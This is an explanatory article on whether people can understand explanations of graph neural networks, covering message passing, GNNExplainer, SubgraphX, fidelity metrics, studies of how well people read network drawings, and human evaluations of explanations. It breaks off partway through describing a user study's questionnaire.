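# Can people understand explanations of graph neural networks? Subgraphs, visual tools and symbolic rules

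## What is a graph neural network, and what does an explanation of one look like?

A graph is a set of things, called nodes, and the links between some of them, called edges. Each node usually has a list of numbers, called its features. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. It computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's vector with those of its neighbours, then makes predictions from these vectors. People use GNNs to recommend products, forecast traffic, detect fraud and screen drugs. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls them the default model class for data with relational structure.

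A trained GNN has many learned weights, and nobody can tell from them why the model classified a particular molecule as toxic. An explainer is an algorithm that produces explanations of a trained model. Most explainers for GNNs return a subgraph explanation, which is a small set of nodes and edges of the input graph offered as the reason for one prediction.

In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Cora, a standard test set, has 2,708 papers in seven research topics, joined by 5,278 links, and each paper has 1,433 features (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026, *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*). The task is to predict each paper's topic.

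A molecule is a graph too, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) uses MUTAG, a collection of 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*.

A medical knowledge graph is messier, with nodes that are named things (drugs, proteins, diseases) and edges that are named relations, such as "drug targets protein". The name on the edge matters because "drug treats disease" and "drug causes disease" join the same two kinds of node but mean opposite things.

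### Message passing

The repeated combining of vectors goes by the name of message passing. Ying and colleagues break each round of it into three steps:

1. For each pair of linked nodes, the network computes a message from their current vectors and, if the edges have types, from the type of relation.
2. Each node aggregates the messages from its neighbours into one, for instance by taking their sum or mean. The order of the neighbours makes no difference.
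3. Each node updates its own vector from the old vector and the aggregated message.

Here is one round on four papers, A, B, C and D. Each has a single feature, the number of times the word "gene" occurs in its abstract. A, B and C are all linked to one another, and D is linked only to C. For simplicity, the message is the neighbour's number, the aggregate is the mean of the messages, and the update averages that mean with the node's own number.

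| Paper | Start | Neighbours' numbers | Mean | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0, 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 4, 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 4, 0, 8 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

D has not affected A so far, because they share no link. But D has raised C's number, and in the second round A averages in C's new number and ends at 2.375. If D had started at 2 instead of 8, A would have ended at 2.125. So after two rounds a node's number depends on everything within two steps of it, and after *k* rounds on everything within *k* steps.

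A real GNN does the same with long vectors. It multiplies them by learned weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Every node uses the same weights, so one trained model can handle graphs of any size. Ying and colleagues call the part of the graph that feeds into a node's prediction its computation graph. An explainer for that prediction can ignore everything outside the computation graph.

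What happens after the last round depends on the task. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, describe the first two cases:

- In **node classification**, a small neural network turns each node's final vector into a class, such as the topic of a paper.
- In **graph classification**, the model first pools all the node vectors into one, by a mean, maximum or sum, and then predicts a label for the whole graph, such as "mutagenic".
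- In **link prediction**, the model takes a pair of nodes and predicts whether an edge should join them, such as a missing link between a drug and a disease.

### GNNExplainer, the standard case

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues published in 2019, is the method that nearly everyone in the field knows. It looks for a small piece of the computation graph, and a few features, that tell the model almost as much as the whole did. Write Y for the predicted label, S for the retained subgraph and F for the retained features. The objective is to choose S and F so as to maximise the mutual information

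MI(Y; S, F) = H(Y) − H(Y | S, F)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model is already trained, so H(Y) is a constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore comes down to minimising the second term, the model's uncertainty about the label when it receives only S and F.

Trying every subgraph is impractical because a neighbourhood with just 30 edges has about a billion subsets of edges. GNNExplainer instead learns a mask, which gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that scales how much the edge counts. It runs the GNN on the masked graph, checks how much probability the model still gives to the label, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent while the GNN's weights stay fixed. One penalty keeps the sum of the mask's values small, and another pushes them towards 0 or 1.

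Low uncertainty alone would be a poor target because a model can be very sure of the wrong class. To explain why a model predicted a particular label, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with a cross-entropy, −log P(predicted label | masked graph), which is low only when the model gives that label a high probability on the masked graph.

A second mask covers the features. To test a feature's importance, GNNExplainer replaces its value with values sampled from the data rather than with zero, because zero can be informative. For example, it can mean that an abstract does not contain the word "gene".

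The output is a weighted subgraph, with a score on each edge and each feature. Removing the edges that score below a threshold leaves a subgraph small enough to draw. On real data, Ying and colleagues set the size limit for the subgraph at 10 and kept at most five features. For a mutagenic molecule from MUTAG, the drawing showed a carbon ring and the groups NH2 and NO2, which chemists already associate with mutations. In graph classification, the remaining edges may not be connected to each other. Ying and colleagues suggest taking the largest connected piece in cases where a disconnected explanation makes no sense, as in chemistry.

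Trimming an explanation with a threshold can change the model's prediction. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) fed GNNExplainer's trimmed subgraphs back into the model on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph in which 80 five-node "houses" are attached to a random network. The predicted class changed in 19% of cases, and in 66% of cases for nodes at the top of a house when six edges were kept. In those cases, a reader would be studying a subgraph that does not lead the model to the prediction it is meant to explain.

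### Other kinds of explanation

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches over connected subgraphs instead of scoring edges one at a time. It starts from the whole graph and prunes nodes along the branches of a search tree. It scores each candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is roughly how much the prediction changes when the subgraph joins the other nodes around it, averaged over many combinations of those nodes.

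A counterfactual explainer looks for the smallest change to the graph that changes the model's prediction. Early versions could only delete edges. Villia and colleagues give a medical example of why adding them is useful. Suppose a model predicts that drugs A and B are safe together. An explainer might find that if drug A also interacted with drug C, the model would predict a raised risk of a hypersensitivity reaction. This is useful to know for a patient who already takes C, and no part of the original graph could have shown it because the interaction between A and C is not in that graph.

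All of these are local explanations: each concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes when the model assigns a class in general, for example with a typical pattern or a logical rule. GNNExplainer has a rudimentary global mode, which aligns the explanations of many nodes in a class and takes a kind of median graph. Most of these methods also work on a model that has already been trained. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with self-interpretable models, which first pick out a subgraph and then predict only from that, often making them somewhat less accurate.

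### Judging an explanation

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people expect or already know. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, a chemist will find an explanation plausible if it marks an NO2 group in a mutagenic molecule, whether or not the model relied on that group. Neither property determines whether a person can use the explanation to predict the model's output, which researchers call simulatability.

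Plausibility is easy to score on artificial data, where the researchers planted a motif (a small recurring pattern such as the house) and know which edges belong to it. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an edge or node inside the motif ranks above one outside it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Early papers often called this score "accuracy", which overstates what it measures. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the planted motif reflects human reasoning, and the network may rely on a variant of the motif or on something correlated with it.

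Faithfulness needs a stand-in, and the usual one is fidelity. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, gives two versions. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to its original prediction:

Fidelity+ = p(whole graph) − p(graph with the explanation removed)

Fidelity− = p(whole graph) − p(explanation alone)

Researchers average Fidelity+ and Fidelity− over many graphs. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+, because the prediction changes a lot when the explanation is removed from the graph, and a low Fidelity−, because the prediction changes little when only the explanation is kept. The survey also defines sparsity as the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out.

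Suppose a model gives a molecule with 20 bonds a 0.92 probability of being mutagenic, and the explanation consists of the three bonds of an NO2 group. The probability falls to 0.31 when those bonds are removed and is 0.85 when only they are kept. Then Fidelity+ is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, Fidelity− is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07, and sparsity is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85.

Fidelity is hard to interpret without sparsity, because an explanation consisting of the entire input already gets the maximum Fidelity+, as *Zorro* (2021) notes. More recent work tends to combine sufficiency and necessity in one score. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures whether the prediction holds when the rest of the graph changes (sufficiency) and whether it changes when the explanation does (necessity), then takes the harmonic mean, so that a low value for either one pulls the score down. Whatever the formula, a molecule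 with a piece cut out may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's prediction for it may be arbitrary.

Real scores are less flattering than the invented ones. The 2020 survey compared explainers on BBBP, a set of molecules with labels for whether they cross from the blood into the brain, at a sparsity of 0.7:

| Method | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) |
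|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.45 | −0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Random choice | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Removing the parts GNNExplainer had marked hurt the prediction slightly less than removing edges at random. The negative value for SubgraphX means that the model was a little more confident on the fragment than on the whole molecule. GNNExplainer did much better on node classification in BA-Shapes. The survey and SubgraphX share authors, which is a reason for some caution about SubgraphX's first place, but the comparison with the random baseline is hard to dispute.

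### From the methods of 2019–2021 to those of 2026

Researchers now use GNNExplainer and SubgraphX mainly as baselines for new methods. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) uses GNNExplainer as a comparison, and *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) uses SubgraphX.

For explaining a trained model, the strongest recent evidence favours Input×Gradient, a simpler method than GNNExplainer or SubgraphX that multiplies each input by the model's sensitivity to it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) ran eight explainers on 10 tasks and produced about two million explanations. One of their measures, pertinence, is how often deleting elements in the explainer's order lowers the model's output faster than deleting them in random order, with 0.5 as the random baseline. In node classification,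 GNNExplainer scored 0.90 for features but only 0.54 for edges, while Input×Gradient scored 0.94 and 0.86. Input×Gradient took about a hundredth of a second, compared with nearly a second for GNNExplainer. It also gives the same answer every time, while GNNExplainer's answer varies somewhat from run to run. SubgraphX was not tested because it did not meet the benchmark's requirements on licensing and on the range of tasks and outputs.

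This result somewhat weakens Ying and colleagues' argument that gradient methods are unsuitable for graphs because an edge is either there or not, while a gradient describes tiny changes. Some evidence still supports their concern. In *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, Integrated Gradients, a close relative of Input×Gradient, scored 0.22 at recovering the planted pattern in one artificial dataset, far below chance, while GNNExplainer scored 0.72. But that test measured plausibility, whereas Nerini and colleagues tested agreement with the model. A method can do badly on the first test and well on the second if the model is not using the planted pattern.

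No counterfactual explainer is clearly best either. Villia and colleagues found that a method called CF² changed the prediction for only 22% of the BBBP molecules, with about two edits each. GCFExplainer changed it for all of them but needed about 17 edits, which effectively produces a different molecule, since the molecules average 25 bonds. A brute-force search through up to two deletions and two additions succeeded for 65%, though many of the results were implausible as explanations.

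The tutorial *GNN Explainers 2.0*, by Khan, Ke and colleagues, groups GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and their contemporaries as "GNN Explainers 1.0" and describes them as less interactive and less focused on users. It calls for tools that let end users and domain experts ask questions and get answers in ordinary language. One reason to want such tools is that explanations can be large. Nerini and colleagues deleted edges in the explainer's order of importance and counted how many deletions it took to change a node's predicted class. They stopped counting at 100 because, in their view, nobody can meaningfully inspect more. Even the best method needed 37 deletions on average.

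## Why is a subgraph harder to read than a marked image or sentence?

An explanation of an image classifier is often a heat map, a coloured layer over a photograph that is brightest where the pixels mattered most to the prediction. If a model labels a photograph "dog" and the brightest area covers the ears, anyone can see that they are ears. Similarly, an explanation of a text classifier often marks the words that mattered most. If a model labels a customer's message "complaint" and the explanation marks "never arrived", anyone who reads English can understand those words.

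For a paper in the citation network Cora, an explainer might return node 1204 joined to nodes 87 and 2310, which are also joined to each other, with a score on each edge. A reader who looks up node 87 finds a row of 1,433 numbers. The subgraph marks the important part of the input, as the heat map does, but the reader does not recognise that part.

A heat map that highlights an animal's ears does not show whether the model used their shape, their colour or the texture of the fur. But the viewer can at least list these possibilities, which is difficult to do with a subgraph of three numbered nodes.

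Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024), in *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, state that people do not understand graph data as easily as text and images. They name difficulties with perception, cognitive workload and spatial awareness. Their short design paper includes no experiment comparing the three kinds of data. Still, small examples can show what the difficulties are, and older research on network drawings gives some idea of how large they are.

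### Perception, workload and spatial awareness

The same graph can look quite different from one drawing to the next, which makes two graphs hard to compare by eye. Four nodes linked in a ring form a square when they are placed in order at its corners. If two neighbouring nodes swap places and keep their links, the drawing becomes a bow tie, with two lines crossing in the middle. The problem quickly gets worse with larger graphs. The five-node "house" from the artificial dataset BA-Shapes can be drawn in 60 different ways on the same five spots of a page, because there are 120 ways to place the nodes and the house's mirror symmetry makes each picture occur twice.

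The same subgraph can be drawn in many ways, and none of them is the correct one, since the GNN never receives a picture. A fraud analyst with ten flagged accounts and ten explanations therefore has to work out which of the subgraphs are the same. Photographs and sentences do not have this problem because pixels have fixed places and words come in an order. Yuan and colleagues similarly point out that algorithms for images and text do not carry over directly to graphs, because graphs are not laid out on a grid.

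A subgraph takes work to read because its nodes can be connected in many ways. Ten nodes form 45 pairs, and each pair may or may not have an edge. Habibi and colleagues expect reading such structures to become tiring over time.

The part of the graph behind a prediction can also be very large. Suppose every node has 20 neighbours and the GNN runs two rounds of message passing. A node's prediction can then depend on its 20 neighbours and the 19 other neighbours of each, or 20 + 20 × 19 = 400 nodes. A third round could add another 380 × 19 = 7,220. These are upper limits, since nodes often share neighbours. Cora is much sparser, with about four links per paper, so the same calculation gives 4 + 4 × 3 = 16 nodes. But those 16 papers and the one they surround still have more than 24,000 feature values in total.

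Explainers are meant to reduce how much of the graph a reader has to look at. A drawing of six edges is manageable, but to judge whether it was reasonable to omit the other edges, the reader has to look at them too.

Spatial awareness matters because the reader has to keep track of several connected nodes at once, in a space where position means little. Things that appear close together in a photograph are usually close together in the scene, or at least in the line of sight. In a network drawing, layout software chooses the positions. It is designed to place linked nodes near each other, but this is not always possible on a flat page, and two nodes may sit side by side even though the shortest route between them takes five steps. Habibi and colleagues suggest three-dimensional drawings that the user can rotate. They built a virtual-reality prototype but had not yet evaluated it with users.

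### How well people read network drawings

Much of the research compares two ways of drawing a graph. A node-link diagram is the usual picture, with dots for nodes and lines for edges. An adjacency matrix is a table with a row and a column for every node and a filled cell wherever two nodes share an edge.

*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) tested how well people could read node-link diagrams and matrices on seven tasks. According to *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs* (Fekete, 2014), participants had to estimate the number of nodes and the number of edges, and find the most connected node, a node by name, an edge between two nodes, a common neighbour and a path. The graphs were random, with 20, 50 or 100 nodes and three levels of density, and participants had 45 seconds for each question.

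On graphs of more than 20 nodes, people did better with matrices than with node-link diagrams on most tasks. With 100 nodes, only 25% found the most connected node in a node-link diagram, compared with 57% in a matrix. When checking whether two highlighted nodes shared an edge, 66% succeeded with a node-link diagram and 92% with a matrix. The exception was path finding, where 99% succeeded with a node-link diagram and 70% with a matrix on 20-node graphs, though with 100 nodes only about half succeeded with either.

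These graphs were unusually dense. The densest had 3,600 edges among 100 nodes, linking nearly three quarters of all possible pairs. Participants also could not move the nodes. Okoe and Jianu (2015), in *Ecological Validity in Quantitative User Studies*, repeated two of the tasks with 90 online participants and a 100-node network of book recommendations, and let people drag the nodes in the node-link diagram. This time people were more accurate with node-link diagrams on both tasks. Okoe and Jianu attribute the reversal mainly to dragging, because pulling a node aside shows where its lines end. That is plausible, but they also replaced the random graph with a real one and reordered the matrix, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of dragging. They recommend node-link diagrams for such tasks regardless of size and density, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one graph at the lowest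 density that Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola had used.

Two larger online experiments do support node-link diagrams for following connections:

- Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017), in *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, collected data from 557 people on a network of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 edges between ingredients that often occur in the same recipe. One of their 14 tasks is close to what a reader of GNN explanations needs: given a node, count the nodes within two edges' reach. People did better on it with the node-link diagram, as they did on most connectivity tasks. When the task was to find the length of a shortest path, many people with a matrix gave up early.
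- Ren, Marusich and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks*, gave 600 people a social network of either 20 or 50 nodes and 17 questions without a time limit. People with node-link diagrams were more accurate and took about a fifth less time. Their lead was smaller on the 50-node network, where accuracy was lower overall. Questions about direct links or about people's home towns were easier than questions that involved shared contacts or routes through other people, although the difference was small for node-link diagrams.

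Okoe and colleagues point out that in a node-link diagram, it can be hard to tell whether a line ends at a node or passes through it. Someone reading an explanation drawn this way could see an edge that does not exist.

GNN explanations usually appear as node-link diagrams, the best format for following paths, but people start to fail at following them even in fairly small diagrams. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 42 static node-link diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes to 22 people with a background in computer science. Participants had to find the shortest path between two orange nodes in each diagram and count the nodes on it, or answer "unsure".

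On graphs with two edges per node, participants were wrong or unsure more than half the time when there were 100 or more nodes. That threshold fell to 75 nodes with four edges per node and to 50 with six. On graphs with six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, about one answer in six was right, the rate expected from random guessing. The 400-node neighbourhood in the example above is more than twice the size of the largest graph in the experiment.

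Yoghourdjian and colleagues also measured brain activity, pupil size and heart rate. Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose as the tasks got harder, then fell for the hardest ones. They attribute the fall to people giving up. The pattern appeared even though the analysis left out "unsure" answers, so if they are right, some people give up on a drawing and answer anyway. Recording only answers or ratings might not reveal this.

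Another result was that features of the whole drawing, such as its size and the number of crossing lines, generally affected difficulty more than features of the shortest path itself. The evidence is limited because the graphs were not designed to test this. But it suggests that even a simple, small explanation may be hard to follow when highlighted inside a crowded graph, and that fading or removing the rest of the graph would help, though the reader would lose the context.

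None of these experiments used explanations of a model, and the graphs on which people failed were much larger than a ten-node explanation. If GNN explanations of that size confuse people, trouble tracing lines can be only a small part of the reason. A highlighted triangle is easy to trace, but it is much harder to tell what the highlighting means.

### One triangle, five rules

Suppose that a GNN screens payment accounts and flags account A as fraudulent. The explainer marks three edges, which join A, B and C in a triangle. B and C both opened last month. A belongs to no other triangle and to no square, and it has no link to a verified shop. (Plain message passing cannot always tell a triangle from a longer ring, so assume that the accounts' features make up for this.)

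Each of the five rules in the table would have flagged A. The columns show what the same rules do with four other accounts.

| The model flags an account if it is in … | One triangle, with old accounts | One square, no triangle | One triangle, with new accounts, and a link to a verified shop | Two triangles, with new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a triangle | flag | clear | flag | flag |
| a triangle with two new accounts | clear | clear | flag | flag |
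| a triangle or a square | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| a triangle, and has no link to a verified shop | flag | clear | clear | flag |
| exactly one triangle | flag | clear | flag | clear |

Someone who has seen only the highlighted triangle cannot tell which of the five rules the model follows, so they cannot reliably predict what it will do with the other accounts. The usual scores, Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, do not help distinguish the rules. Under all five, the model still flags A when it receives only the triangle and clears A when the triangle is removed, so the explanation gets perfect scores on both.

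Feature scores would help with the second rule, since they could mark the ages of B and C. For the other rules, the reader needs more examples or a different kind of explanation.

People will probably choose the interpretation that fits what they already believe about fraud. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, raise this worry about XGNN, a method that explains a whole class by generating a graph that the model scores highly for that class. They write that the meaning of such a graph is not always intelligible, and that leaving users to interpret it can introduce human bias. A bare graph can therefore be ambiguous even when it explains a whole class rather than a single prediction.

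### Absences, counts and alternatives

Three of the five rules involve something that a highlighted subgraph cannot express by itself.

The rule about the verified shop depends on a missing edge, so an explainer that selects from the existing nodes and edges can't show it. A counterfactual explainer that can add edges might show that the model would clear A if A had that edge, but this reveals only one missing edge at a time.

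A drawing of a subgraph contains a definite number of nodes, so it doesn't show whether a rule sets a minimum, an exact number or a maximum. A node drawn with four neighbours is compatible with "at least three", "exactly four" and "at most seven". Xuanyuan and colleagues searched for logical descriptions of when individual neurons in trained GNNs (single entries of the node vectors) are active. In a model that sorts networks of film actors into action and romance, they found a neuron that is active for nodes with at most seven neighbours and is a strong sign of action. Another is active for nodes with at most five neighbours and is a strong sign of romance. An actor with four neighbours activates both, so a drawing of that actor and the four neighbours would illustrate two rules that point to opposite genres.

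In one model of mutagenic molecules, a neuron responds to atoms that are neither fluorine nor chlorine and that have exactly one carbon neighbour. Highlighting one of these atoms might show an oxygen next to a carbon. A chemist could easily read that but would be very unlikely to guess the rule from it.

Xuanyuan and colleagues chose the basic terms for these descriptions, such as "is next to a carbon", and the search could combine them only with "and", "or" and "not". A different vocabulary might have produced different rules. For the film networks, however, the match was very good, and many neurons got a perfect score with descriptions that used only the number of neighbours.

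In the remaining case, "a triangle or a square", a local explanation shows only the shape that applied to the account being explained. An analyst who sees triangles in eight explanations and squares in two may suspect an either/or rule. But the model could also have learned two separate rules, or it could be responding to a property that triangles and squares share, such as being a closed ring.

Heat maps have the same gaps. A heat map of one dog photograph cannot mark a collar that the dog is not wearing, or show that the model would have accepted a tail in place of ears. The gaps may be more serious for graphs because many GNNs can easily use the number of neighbours a node has. When a network adds up the messages from a node's neighbours, the size of the sum depends on how many there are. In the film model, almost every active neuron was sensitive to that number.

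### When a subgraph is easy to read

Many graphs have named nodes. Habibi and colleagues trained a GNN to predict a hardship score for each neighbourhood of Chicago, ran GNNExplainer on it and drew the results on a map of the city. Each node is a neighbourhood with a fixed place on the map, which largely avoids the problem that the same graph can be drawn in many ways. Someone who knows Chicago can look at a thick line between two neighbourhoods and ask whether it makes sense for one to affect the prediction for the other. Habibi and colleagues believe that both AI experts and domain experts could understand the map, but had not tested this.

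A pattern can also be readable when the individual nodes have no names. In Reddit-Binary, a standard test set, each graph is an online thread with users as nodes and replies as edges. The task is to tell question-and-answer threads from discussions. Xuanyuan and colleagues found neurons that respond to a few users linked to many others, which looks like a few experts answering everyone's questions. That interpretation is easy to see once the reader knows what the nodes and edges stand for. The most familiar patterns of this kind come from chemistry, such as carbon rings and the NO2 group.

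Yuan and colleagues, who developed SubgraphX, make a more general case for subgraphs. They argue that motifs are simple building blocks of complex networks and may determine how those networks function, in fields from biochemistry and ecology to neurobiology and engineering. This would make the subgraph the natural unit of explanation. They also argue that people find disconnected nodes hard to understand, so SubgraphX returns only connected subgraphs.

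The argument about function is reasonable where researchers have independently worked out what a motif does, but it is little help for a payment or citation network in which nobody has. Yuan and colleagues cite their own 2020 survey, rather than a test with readers, for the claim that people find subgraphs more intelligible. They are also comparing connected subgraphs with scattered nodes and edges, rather than with marked images or sentences. A connected piece could well be easier to read than scattered edges and still be harder than a marked photograph.

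A subgraph can still be ambiguous when it shows a familiar pattern. In the mutagenicity model, Xuanyuan and colleagues found at least three neurons that act more or less as NO2 detectors, each with a slightly different logical description. A chemist who saw only a highlighted NO2 group could not tell which of these neurons was responsible.

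## How have researchers tested whether a subgraph explanation helps a person?

Few papers on explainable AI include any test with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers by keyword. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people were involved in the evaluation, and 128 of those included some kind of human study, which is 0.7% of the total. The search may have missed studies that use other terms. It also covered explanations of every kind of model, so the share for GNNs could be different, but it would have to be many times higher for human testing to be common.

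### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

- In an **application-grounded** evaluation, real users do a real task. For example, fraud analysts work through actual cases with and without explanations, and researchers count the mistakes they catch.
- In a **human-grounded** evaluation, people do a simplified task. They can be lay people, which makes the experiment cheaper and allows a larger sample.
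- In a **functionally-grounded** evaluation, nobody takes part. A formula stands in for the quality of the explanation.

For real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. They consider formulas most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated them, but formulas may also be acceptable when a method is still immature or when testing it on people would be unethical.

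Fidelity and sparsity are functionally-grounded measures. To justify them as proxies for human understanding, researchers would need experiments showing that people understand higher-scoring subgraphs better, and there are hardly any. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), a paper on counterfactual explanations of graphs, still measures "understandability" by how little the explanation changes the graph, for instance by the fraction of edges added or removed. A short list of edits is probably easier to take in than a long one, but a small explanation can still be ambiguous. The highlighted triangle in the fraud example had only three edges and fitted five different rules.

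### Predicting what the model will do

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three simplified tasks for people. They can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation). Forward simulation is the standard test of simulatability. For the fraud model, it could go like this:

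1. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups.
2. Both groups see the same accounts and whether the model flagged them. One group also sees the highlighted subgraph for each account.
3. Everyone then sees new accounts, without explanations, and predicts what the model will do.
4. Researchers compare the two groups' scores.

If the group with explanations gets 75% right and the control group gets 74%, the explanations taught people almost nothing. People in both groups learned from the examples or already knew something about fraud.

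The new accounts should include some that the model gets wrong. Otherwise, a volunteer who is good at spotting fraud can score well while ignoring the model. The third step should also leave out the explanations, because they can give away the answer. If every flagged account comes with a highlighted triangle, volunteers only need to look for the highlighting.

Results from other kinds of models are not very encouraging. *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Teufel, Torresi and Friederich, 2023) reviews several human studies. In one, explanations made no significant difference to how well people predicted the behavior of a model that answers questions about images. In another, on a model that classifies the sentiment of text, only a few of the explanation methods helped. Participants in such studies report forgetting relevant examples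 they saw earlier. Their abilities also vary a lot, so detecting a modest benefit requires a large sample.

Explanations can also make people worse at the task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments on image classifiers with 1,150 online participants, who saw five training examples and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. One group saw explanations, one saw none, and another saw maps that marked the visually striking parts of each image and had nothing to do with the classifier. These maps were meant to test whether any extra picture would help by making people pay more attention, but they made people worse at predicting the classifier's output.

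### Judging, accepting and liking

Many studies don't measure whether people can predict the model's output. The table shows what they measure instead, and how each score can be high even if nobody understands the model.

| Measure | Question for a fraud analyst | How the score can be high without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Will the model flag this new account? | The analyst knows fraud well, and the model is usually right |
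| Judging the output | The model flagged this account. Is it really fraudulent? | The explanation contains useful evidence about the account, whether or not the model used it |
| Accepting the explanation | Is this triangle a convincing reason for the flag? | The triangle fits what the analyst already believes |
| Liking the explanation | Would you rather have this drawing or this paragraph? | The drawing looks attractive |

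People can accept a recommendation without understanding the explanation for it. Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, interviewed 12 people about a book recommendation that came with a graph of readers and books. One participant called the recommendation relevant because they knew and liked the author, although they did not see how the recommendation was connected to anything in the explanation.

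In a second study, Delarue and colleagues showed 66 people three explanations of the same recommendation: a sentence naming similar books, a graph linking books with shared readers, and a chart of feature importance. The graph was the most popular, with 29 people ranking it first, but the sentence scored significantly higher than the graph on what the researchers call objective understanding. This measure is less objective than its name suggests, because it averages how strongly people agreed with statements about why they got the recommendation, such as that the book was popular with other readers. Participants did not have to predict what the system would recommend next.

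*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people can prefer the less useful format. Its controlled online study, with 204 participants, compared graphs with text as explanations of a language model's reasoning rather than a GNN. In the graphs, nodes were claims and edges showed which claims supported or opposed others. The text contained the same information. Participants answered a question, read the reasoning, and could then revise their answer. For 5 of the 15 questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

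On both verbal and visual puzzles, people were more satisfied with the explanation format that helped them less. On verbal logic puzzles, people with the graph followed the wrong reasoning about 14 percentage points less often than people with text, but found the graph more demanding. On visual pattern puzzles, people with the graph were 23 points less likely to correct the AI's errors.

This is a problem for much of the human evidence on GNN explanations, which consists of preferences and ratings. In the survey for *GnnXemplar* (2025), people preferred text to a subgraph in 200 of 300 choices. *GraphXAIN* (2024) collected ratings from 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. In *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders (extended version)* (2024), about 79% of 30 students chose a summary subgraph over separate paths. The raters in *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025)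 were its authors. They did not know which method produced each explanation, but there were only ten tasks, and only one person rated the explanations for Cora.

### Which subgraphs do people accept?

In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) varied the quality of the subgraphs rather than only surveying people's preferences. They wanted to know how simulatability and counterfactual relevance jointly affect whether people accept an explanation.

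They use "simulatability" in an unusual way. For them, it is a property of the subgraph that a computer can calculate, made up of simplicity (the subgraph has no more than a set number of nodes) and faithfulness. Let y be the class probabilities that the model gives on the full graph, and y′ the ones it gives on the explanation alone. Then faithfulness is

ν(explanation) = −[KL(y ‖ y′) + KL(y′ ‖ y)]

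where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A perfect explanation scores 0 and all others score below that. This is closer to Fidelity− than to the usual meaning of simulatability, since no person has to predict anything.

For counterfactual relevance, Liu and colleagues remove a piece of the explanation and check how much worse the remainder reproduces the original prediction:

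μ = [ν(explanation) − ν(remainder)] / size of the removed piece

Suppose there are only two topics, and the model gives a paper probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the full graph. On the explanation alone it gives 0.7 and 0.3, so ν is −0.054 (with natural logarithms). After two edges are removed it gives 0.4 and 0.6, and ν falls to −0.717. Counterfactual relevance is (−0.054 + 0.717)/2 = 0.33. Dividing by the size of the removed piece favours small removals that have a large effect. Without this division, removing everything except the paper itself could give a high score.

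Liu and colleagues expected people to evaluate an explanation in two stages. They would first check quickly whether it reproduces the prediction, and they would put effort into thinking about causes only if it did. The idea comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

For the experiment, they picked five papers from Cora and made two explanations for each, one with high and one with low simulatability. Each of these ten cases also came with two counterfactuals, which differed in their relevance. Participants saw the original graph, the explanation and both counterfactuals, with nodes coloured by predicted topic and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for each graph. Liu and colleagues recruited people who had used Google Scholar, told them they were evaluating a graph-based search engine, and gave them two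 practice cases. After each case, participants answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

- How well does the explanation reproduce the prediction from the full graph?
- How important was the piece missing from the first counterfactual?
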